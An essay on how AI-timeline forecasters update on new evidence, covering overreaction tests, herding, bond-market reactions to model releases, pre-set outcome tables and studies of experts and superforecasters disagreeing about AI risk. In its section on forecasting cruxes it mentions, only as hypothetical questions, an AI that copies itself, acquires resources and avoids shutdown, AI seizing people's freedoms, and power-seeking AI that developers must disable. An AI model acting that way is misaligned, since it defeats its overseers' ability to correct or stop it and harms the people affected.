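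The economists tested this on 500 people with two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card from a deck chosen at random and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The economists varied how uneven the decks were, which changed how informative a single card was.

Almost everyone updated in the right direction. But when the card was very weak evidence, people reacted as if it were twice as strong. If 52% of the green deck are spades and 52% of the purple deck are diamonds, a spade should raise the probability of the green deck from 50% to 52%. Someone who treats the spade as twice as strong goes to 54%. When the card was strong evidence, people updated too little.

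The overreaction appeared only when less than 60% of a deck belonged to its main suit, which may be why earlier researchers missed it. The economists cite a survey of 21 papers on similar experiments, none of which used a single signal that weak.

Because cards are an artificial test, the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. A first-quarter basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence about who will win, while a fourth-quarter one is strong evidence. Compared with an independent statistical estimate, the fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter.

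Nobody has run these experiments on AI forecasters. If they behave like the participants, the stream of minor releases is the bigger danger for them. A forecaster might start at 50% and see ten announcements, each of which alone would justify a move to 52%. If all ten point the same way, she should end up at 69%, but if she treats each as twice as strong as it is, she will reach 83%. If they point in different directions, her errors may cancel by the end, but her forecast will have swung more than it should have along the way.

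The theory assumes that people know in which direction news should move their estimates. With AI they sometimes don't. One forecaster may take a modest release as a sign of slow progress, while another suspects the company of holding back its best model.

### A test for excess movement

Researchers can detect some overreaction without knowing what a forecaster saw or how she should have interpreted it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares the movement in her probability, p, with the reduction in her uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, a rational forecaster's movement equals the reduction in her uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should usually be learning something and becoming surer.

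Suppose that over a year a forecaster puts the probability of an agreed milestone arriving by the end of 2030 at 0.40, then 0.55, then 0.35, then 0.60.

| Revision | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.55 to 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 0.35 to 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Total movement | | 0.1250 |

Her uncertainty was 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 at the start and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 at the end, so the reduction is zero. Her excess movement is her movement minus this reduction, or 0.125 − 0 = 0.125.

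The rule that they match on average follows from the expected-evidence rule. If a probability goes from p to q, a little algebra gives

movement − reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's average q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Excess movement is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so the test detects forecasters who drift back towards 50% without good reason.

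Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

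One series proves very little, because a forecaster who updates correctly can still be unlucky. Three announcements with likelihood ratios of about 1.8, 0.44 and 2.8 would produce the series in the table without any mistake by the forecaster. For a single series that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total movement above 2.07 is enough to reject rational updating at the usual 5% level. They suspect from simulations that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which is still more than ten times the movement in the table. For collections of forecasts, they recommend using their standard test only when the total movement is at least 3, and reaching that would take 24 series like this one.

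The test also needs an event with a fixed definition and deadline. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which gives the test a scale, but a predicted quantity has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be common for a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A median year presents the same difficulty because it could move a lot while the underlying probabilities barely change. If a forecaster's probability of the milestone is 48% by the end of 2032 and reaches only 50% by the end of 2035, adding two percentage points to her probability for each year moves her median from 2035 to 2032.

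Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 can at least go into the formula, because he gave probabilities for fixed dates. He lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, a movement of 0.01 against a reduction in uncertainty of 0.06. Movement is smaller than uncertainty reduction for any single step further from 50%, so this gap isn't evidence of underreaction.

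Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange moved by about the right amount overall. Brown and Chan (2025) report in *How Much Can I Make?* that ordinary people's expectations of their own pay, as recorded in a national survey, moved more than five times as much as the rational benchmark allows.

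Updating too much and updating too little can cancel out in an overall average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied the same test to about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news revealed little. In the last two weeks before an option expired, the excess movement disappeared or prices moved too little. If AI timelines behave like these markets, forecasts of distant milestones should swing too much.

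Confirmation bias can also make a forecaster update too little, because she keeps finding support for her first view and grows confident too easily. Someone who has held the same AI timeline for years, and has become surer of it after every release, could look admirably consistent even if her forecast is poor.

### How AI timelines have moved since 2023

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts for AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Most of them shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, though a few, such as Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all lengthened their timelines, and only Benjamin Todd shortened his. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast shortened it.

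The tracker's author admits that some forecasts fit the shared definition only loosely. The chart also rounds each forecast's date to one of four points, so it can show which way people's forecasts moved over a period but not which announcement came just before a change.

Kokotajlo et al. and Lifland et al. of the AI Futures Project published these medians for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its software engineers.

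| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median forecasts about two years earlier in less than eight months, after moving them later during 2025. The medians don't show that Lifland was much less certain. In August, Kokotajlo put 90% on the milestone arriving by April 2030, while Lifland put 90% on it arriving by October 2070.

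Excess movement would produce reversals like these, but the medians alone can't establish it. The group also publishes whole curves, so someone could read off each person's probability for a fixed date at every revision and run the test. However, there would be far too few revisions. If each one changed a probability by 15 points, it would take more than 130 to reach the recommended total.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's predicted date for general AI drifted later during 2021, then fell steeply in 2022 and 2023. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major models. From three weeks before to three weeks after each date, the median prediction for general AI moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13.

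The separate Metaculus date for *weakly* general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though the individuals on FutureSearch's tracker were shortening their timelines in the last part of that period. These changes don't necessarily conflict, because the milestones differ and a year without the event rules out some of the earliest forecast dates, which pushes the median later. A crowd's median can also change when its participants change, even if nobody changes their mind.

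FutureSearch's author notes that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update, but he feels he knows which way he will update next. Under the expected-evidence rule, he should either update now or expect a small chance of a large update in the opposite direction.

### Herding or shared evidence

If many forecasters lengthen their timelines one year and shorten them the next, they may be copying each other. They may also be reacting sensibly to the same evidence, since they all see the same releases and most follow METR's measurements.

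There is some direct evidence that forecasters influence each other. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift needed at 20, so the uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression was that the growth was slower.

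The milestone arrives in May 2028 if the doubling time is five months, and around November 2027 if it is 3.5 months. By this method, deferring to colleagues made Kokotajlo's date about six months later. Deferring was probably sensible, since Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but it means that his forecast and Lifland's aren't independent.

Deferring to others causes errors when it leads people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and both see a result with a likelihood ratio of 2, so each should move to 67%. If each then treats the other's move as new evidence of equal strength, both will move to 80%. The second update is a mistake because each forecaster's first move reflected only the result they had both seen.

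The timing and order of updates could help show whether forecasters are responding to shared evidence or herding. If they are responding to shared evidence, those who haven't seen each other's numbers should move by similar amounts soon after a release. If they are herding, those who publish later should move towards those who published first, even when nothing new has come out in between. An organiser could test this by collecting everyone's probabilities privately before showing them to the group. The published record of AI timelines doesn't allow this comparison, but both explanations are probably partly right.

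### DeepSeek and GPT-5

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in a day, nearly $600 billion. Many people concluded that China had caught up and that advanced AI no longer needed huge amounts of computing power. Much of the excitement was about a training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for the model underneath R1, and it excluded the cost of research before the final training run.

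People updated too far after the releases of both R1 and GPT-5, in opposite directions. Mowshowitz later called GPT-5 the reverse of the DeepSeek moment. He thought both were good models, but R1's presentation made it seem like a much bigger breakthrough than it was, while GPT-5 seemed like a failure because OpenAI had raised expectations too high and handled the launch badly.

The comparison fits the distinction between strength and weight, since a surprising price or a clumsy launch is vivid but tells people little about the pace of progress. But it is one commentator's reading of two events, and nobody recorded a panel's probabilities before and after each. Nvidia's share price is a poor substitute for such a record, because if training had become much cheaper, AI might arrive sooner even as Nvidia sold fewer chips.

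### Bond prices around model releases

Government bonds avoid part of that problem, because what they pay doesn't depend on how well any AI company does. Andrews and Farboodi reasoned that investors who expected AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. A change in rates around releases would therefore suggest that investors were revising their beliefs about AI.

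Yields on US government bonds fell after releases, at some maturities by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with dates picked at random within each year. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a p-value of 0.04 for the three weeks on either side of a release and 0.13 for the six weeks on either side, so the evidence that the fall lasted is weaker than the evidence that yields fell at all.

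They then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for AI moved earlier afterwards. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it did, and showed no significant change around the other 13. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by more. Investors and Metaculus forecasters seem to have drawn similar conclusions from the releases, or at least to have reacted to the same news.

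This doesn't show whether investors reacted by the right amount. A fall in yields that reversed within days would have suggested an overreaction. There was no such reversal, but six weeks is a short time to judge a belief about the coming decades.

It is also unclear what investors had come to believe. In the economists' simplest model, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in growth would total about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. For example, good news about AI might enrich wealthy people who save a lot, or make government debt look safer.

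The type of release also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends an earlier version of the same work by separating open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which companies keep private. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. These patterns could change as more releases accumulate, since the paper has about 30 main events, 16 of them in 2025. The share prices of Nvidia and the S&P 500 companies mostly moved as usual around the same dates, so the Nvidia crash of January 2025 wasn't typical.

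### Small, frequent steps

The best evidence on how good forecasters update comes from a tournament on world politics. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters who answered 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. The average forecaster revised once per question, by 20 percentage points, while superforecasters revised about four times, by an average of 11 points each time.

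The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They used the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of each probability and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates averaged 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43. People who often re-entered the same number also tended to be less accurate.

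Making small updates and updating often seem to help forecasters for different reasons. Frequent updaters read more news, and they were no better than others at the start of a question but improved as it went on. People who made small updates were better from the start, so they had less to correct.

Forecasters can't expect to improve by shrinking their updates. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates of different sizes. Updates 30% smaller made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while updates 20–30% larger made them about 0.3% more accurate. By this measure, the forecasters had reacted slightly too little. But by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, they had moved too much on average, and only those who made small updates had moved by about the right amount.

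Both can be true if people's estimates swung too much but still ended up changing less than the evidence warranted. Overreacting to weak news and underreacting to strong news would produce that pattern, though the study didn't test this explanation.

The typical tournament question lasted less than three months, and forecasters then found out how they had done. AGI forecasters may wait decades for an answer, so they have fewer chances to learn how large their updates should be. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, which is at least the more promising habit because the group will have to look at the evidence regularly.

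### When a large jump is right

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where information arrives in a few large pieces. The result of a drug trial, for example, can justify a large change in a forecast in one day. AI research is somewhat like this, since companies work in private for months and outsiders then learn a lot at once.

A forecaster can check a large jump in her probability for a claim by working out the likelihood ratio it requires. Going from 20% to 80% takes her odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so the evidence has to be 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Few announcements are that informative. Even METR's November finding had a ratio of only about 3 for the reader who allowed for a possible artefact.

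Someone who hasn't looked at the evidence for two years may need to make a large update even if no single announcement was remarkable. Five independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.75 each have a combined ratio of about 16, which is enough to raise a probability from 20% to 80%. A person who reads all five in one weekend should make that whole update at once, rather than in the five steps taken by someone who followed the results as they came out.

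A justified jump can score very badly on the test for excess movement. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance and would go to 60% on seeing a finding she thinks has a 4% chance of appearing. If it appears, her movement is 0.20 and her uncertainty rises by 0.11, so her excess movement is about 0.31. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to 13%, and her excess movement is about −0.013. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results cancel exactly. An observer could easily conclude from the jump that she overreacts to everything, unless they also knew how little she had moved after all the reports that found nothing.

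## Deciding in advance what an announcement will count for

If a forecaster writes down beforehand how each possible result would change her probabilities, other people can check whether she overreacted, and she will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result after seeing it. One person can do this with a small table in an hour, while more elaborate methods have taken dozens of people several months. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting studies of AI experts and superforecasters, but those studies asked about the risk of catastrophe rather than the date of a milestone.

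### A table of outcomes

Suppose METR is about to test a company's new flagship model. The record 50% time horizon is 40 hours, set six months ago, and horizons have been doubling every four months, so the trend predicts about 113 hours. A forecaster gives a 40% chance to an agreed milestone arriving before 2030. (All these numbers are illustrative.) She can prepare for the result in four steps:

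1. List results that cover every possible score, with exact boundaries. She counts 80 to 160 hours as on trend, which corresponds to a doubling time of between three and six months.
2. Assume that the milestone is coming before 2030, and give each result a probability, so that they total 100%.
3. Do the same on the assumption that it isn't.
4. Use Bayes' rule to work out her new probability after each result.

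| METR's estimate | Chance if the milestone comes before 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 hours (below trend) | 15% | 35% | 27% | 22% |
| 80 to 160 hours (on trend) | 45% | 50% | 48% | 37.5% |
| Over 160 hours (above trend) | 40% | 15% | 25% | 64% |

To check her work, she multiplies each probability in the last column by the chance of that result:

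0.27 × 0.222 + 0.48 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.40

This matches the 40% she started with. If she had filled in the last column by feel, she might have guessed that she would go to 35%, 45% or 70%. Weighted by the same overall chances, these average 49%, so she would have to raise her forecast today or expect to be less impressed later.

The middle row's score of 113 hours would be a new record, nearly three times the old one. It should still lower her forecast slightly, because she thought fast progress would probably produce a higher score. Without the table, she could easily have taken the record as a reason to shorten her timeline.

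Her probabilities should be for the score METR publishes, which can differ a lot from the model's true ability. Wide error bars make the two middle columns more alike, which makes the updates smaller. She should also add a row for METR publishing nothing by a certain date. Under the table, she should write her auxiliary beliefs, such as whether the company will submit its strongest model.

Part of such a table already exists for some forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel whose members forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Those forecasts supply the overall chance of each score. The panelists could complete the table by estimating how likely each score would be on a short timeline and on a long one.

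The case for these tables rests on probability theory, with some indirect support from general psychology. Considering the opposite result reduces bias more than trying to be fair, and filling in a table makes a forecaster do this before she knows which result she will want to explain away. The table makes her likelihoods visible, but they are still guesses. If she had given an above-trend score a 30% chance on a short timeline instead of 40%, her probability of a short timeline after that score would be 57% instead of 64%.

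### Choosing which questions to ask

A table is useful only if the results in it would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find questions whose answers would change a forecast. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which makes some final outcome more or less likely. The final outcome in their study was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

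The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability for the final outcome, then named events that would change that probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the result. For example, one question resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or take away certain other freedoms on a similar scale.

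Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers scored each question by its value of information, or how much the answer should change a forecaster's beliefs on average. They expressed this as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

This score favours questions whose answers are in doubt. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose a forecaster is at 20%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would take her to 90%, finding out whether it happens removes only about 2% of her uncertainty on average, because it probably won't. A question with two equally likely answers, one taking her to 30% and the other to 10%, removes over 6%. By the same measure, METR's score in the table above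 removes about 7%.

The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the five most popular AI questions on each of two forecasting sites.

| Question from the interviews | Uncertainty removed | Popular question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away the freedoms of many people in a country | 3.55% | The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
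| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference. The comparison is a little unfair to the sites, because their users choose questions that interest them rather than questions that would help predict something else. Still, a question like the Turing test bet can attract a lot of attention while giving these forecasters almost no information about the outcome they were asked to predict.

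The study had only eight forecasters, and they made some of their judgements in a minute or less. It was also labour-intensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, with only one or two questions written from each. A larger problem is that the forecasters only said how they would update. The researchers plan to check whether they do when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

The experts and superforecasters also seemed to find different questions informative. The superforecasters mostly wanted to know about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had aligned AI. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may not capture the disagreement. One remedy it describes is to take another person's breakdown of the problem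 and fill in your own probabilities.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator, and agree in advance on what evidence should change each person's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Institute in April and May 2023 on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, mostly safety researchers.

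The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 superforecasters and experts took part, with rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Neither group persuaded the other much. By the end, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, though the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other, or that the superforecasters hadn't heard the best arguments.

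The second study gave them more opportunity. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the participants' forecasts. The researchers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030.

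The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

An ideal crux would bring the groups together once they knew the answer. The researchers give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They could settle almost all of their disagreement by waiting until 2030.

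The real participants found nothing like that. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They didn't ask how several answers together would affect people, but even if ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, about 60% of the original gap would be left.

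The groups' median forecasts show why the questions did so little.

| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics: if yes | Sceptics: if no | Concerned: if yes | Concerned: if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds the dangerous capabilities | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32.4% |
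| American economic growth averages over 4% a year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

Finding the dangerous capabilities would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten, but the two groups would still be 24 points apart. Because the sceptics start near zero, the expected-evidence rule also prevents any question from having a large expected effect on them in percentage points.

By the researchers' measure, the question about economic growth was essentially uninformative about the risk for the median person in each group. So was a question about whether AI systems would write academic articles and popular apps by themselves. An announcement about either would therefore probably not have changed most of these people's risk estimates much, even if it changed their timelines a lot.

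The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar chances that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. A forecaster could therefore shorten her timeline for very capable AI after a model launch without changing her mind about what would follow.

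### What the lack of convergence says about bias

People with such different starting points would need very strong evidence to converge, so the participants' failure to agree need not be a sign of bias. To go from a 0.1% to a 25% probability of catastrophe, a sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if AI is going to cause one as if it isn't. Eight weeks of discussion are unlikely to supply that, even to someone who weighs every argument fairly.

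The study counts against the idea that the two groups simply misunderstood each other, because at the end each could summarise most of the other's arguments well. (One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out a point from the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.) But good summaries don't rule out biased assimilation, since someone can describe an argument accurately and still judge it too harshly because they dislike its conclusion.

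Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to doubt. These differences in priors can arise with or without bias.

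Commenters argued about which side was more likely to be biased. One thought the concerned group had more at stake, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. He took the superforecasters' refusal to move as a strong sign that the arguments were weak. He seems to understate the sceptics' stake, since they had already recorded low forecasts in the tournament and the researchers had recruited them as sceptics because of those forecasts.

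Another commenter suggested that the concerned participants used longer arguments because they were predicting a break with history and had to explain it, whereas a sceptic could point out that nothing like this had happened before. A third proposed checking whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a belief they are attached to. The researchers also want to know whether the difference appears in other debates.

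The influence of peers is just as hard to interpret. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned participants, one of the most informative was whether respected alignment researchers would. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising evidence. In either case, the groups trusted different people, so they could keep disagreeing for years while each paid close attention to its own experts.

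The design can't separate these explanations. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts in the field, so the groups differed in training, social circle and perhaps temperament as well as in their views about AI. A study would need to include concerned superforecasters and more sceptical safety researchers to tell which of these differences mattered.

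Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration report similar results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but many came away with a better idea of when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most thought the research was of very high quality. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the sample left out anyone who had given up in frustration.

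Those scholars also had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could design an experiment and see the result. People arguing about catastrophe by 2100 have to rely on indirect signs. Even in science, a test on which every side can make a prediction may be a compromise. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, notes that some theories need auxiliary hypotheses to predict anything about a given experiment. Their supporters then have little confidence in the prediction and learn little if it fails. Timeline forecasters could make the same mistake by agreeing on a benchmark that both sides can make predictions about but neither thinks is important.

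### Several yardsticks and a broad timeline

A forecaster can avoid depending on one disputed measure by deciding in advance to use several. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive: METR's time horizon, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers) and revenue. Each author weighted the three methods, and the model combined them. Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift because they were much less uncertain about the level of uplift required for an Automated Coder.

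Kokotajlo's figures for a simple version of the uplift method support that preference. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the milestone by less than four months. The estimate of *present* uplift matters much more. He put it at 2, but considered 1.04 a plausible lower bound, based on a METR study that probably missed some of the people who find AI most useful. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. An uplift of 1.04 would move the method's date from May 2028 to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 to autumn 2027.

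The three methods produced quite similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the dates are not independent forecasts, because each method sets only the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model is the same. If the model overstates how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates will be too early.

Fixing the weights beforehand also limits how far one announcement can move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's three methods give the milestone a 60%, 50% and 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, with weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. Her overall forecast is 49%. If a remarkable time-horizon score raises the first figure from 60% to 80%, the overall forecast rises to 55%. To justify a larger move, she would have to say what the score implies about uplift or revenue. Without fixed weights, she might rely most on whichever measure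 had just produced a striking result.

The same reasoning supports keeping a timeline broad, with some probability on both early and late dates. In August, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, a 50% chance by January 2029 and a 90% chance by January 2050. His median fell in the month when the next American president takes office, so a government that took his forecast seriously would need plans that could continue under a new administration. It would also need a plan in case the milestone took another twenty years.

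A broad timeline makes surprises easier to handle. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on a model that gives some finding a 4% chance and 10% on a rival that gives it a 20% chance. If the finding appears, her probability for the rival rises to 36%. She must change her forecast, but she already has an explanation for the result and knows roughly how much to trust it. If she had given the rival no weight, she would have to invent an explanation afterwards, when it is easiest to choose one that protects her old view.

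A forecaster who spreads probability thinly over a whole century will rarely be badly wrong but won't be much help to anyone planning for the next five years. Being unsure about the date is also no reason to ignore good evidence. A broad timeline should narrow as results come in, and if it never does, the forecaster probably isn't learning from them.

### Results that nobody listed

Announcements often contain evidence that nobody put in a table beforehand. Before November 2026, few outsiders would have thought to list a disclosure that Anthropic's internal capabilities index had accelerated, with most of the reasoning redacted. A forecaster can add a row for "something else", but she can't know in advance how it should change her forecast. When unlisted evidence appears, she can at least write down her likelihood ratio before she reads how other people reacted.

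She can also make a table of claims about the world instead of announcements. Redwood Research's condition for a large update was that AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive in a strict sense, regardless of who reported the figure or how. A simulation can also help. The AI Futures Project didn't have to predict METR's report, because its model already contained the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which could be looked up afterwards.

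The other danger is that forecasters will reinterpret the table once they see the result. A sceptic who wrote that he would move to 64% if the score exceeded 160 hours may decide that the score doesn't count because the tasks were too tidy. If he already knew how tidy they were, he should have allowed for it when he set his probabilities. He has better grounds for an exception if METR reveals something new, such as evidence that the model had seen the answers. To make excuses harder, he can publish the table beforehand and let someone with the opposite view decide which row applies.

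Even an honest forecaster may find that the event isn't what she had pictured. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless malfunction that only technically meets the definition, so their updates are for different events. The researchers also noticed that their question could be read as asking either how an event would change the risk or what forecasters would learn from it about the world. New AI regulations, for example, might reduce the risk but also be a sign that something alarming had led governments to pass them.

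A detailed description of each result reduces this problem but can't remove it. If a forecaster has to depart from her table, she should publish both the table's probability and her new one, and explain the difference. After a few years, she could compare the two sets of numbers to find out whether her exceptions had improved her forecasts.

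## Recalibrating forecasts with the track record

A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction can correct for it without waiting for another announcement. If events she calls unlikely keep happening, she can use her past errors to work out how much to raise her next low probability. This is called recalibration, and it requires forecasts whose outcomes are known. Several groups have graded such forecasts about AI, so most of the evidence in this section comes from AI forecasters. None of it concerns the date of AGI, because forecasts of that date can't be graded yet.

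### What people expected of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most respondents had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
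|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
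| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

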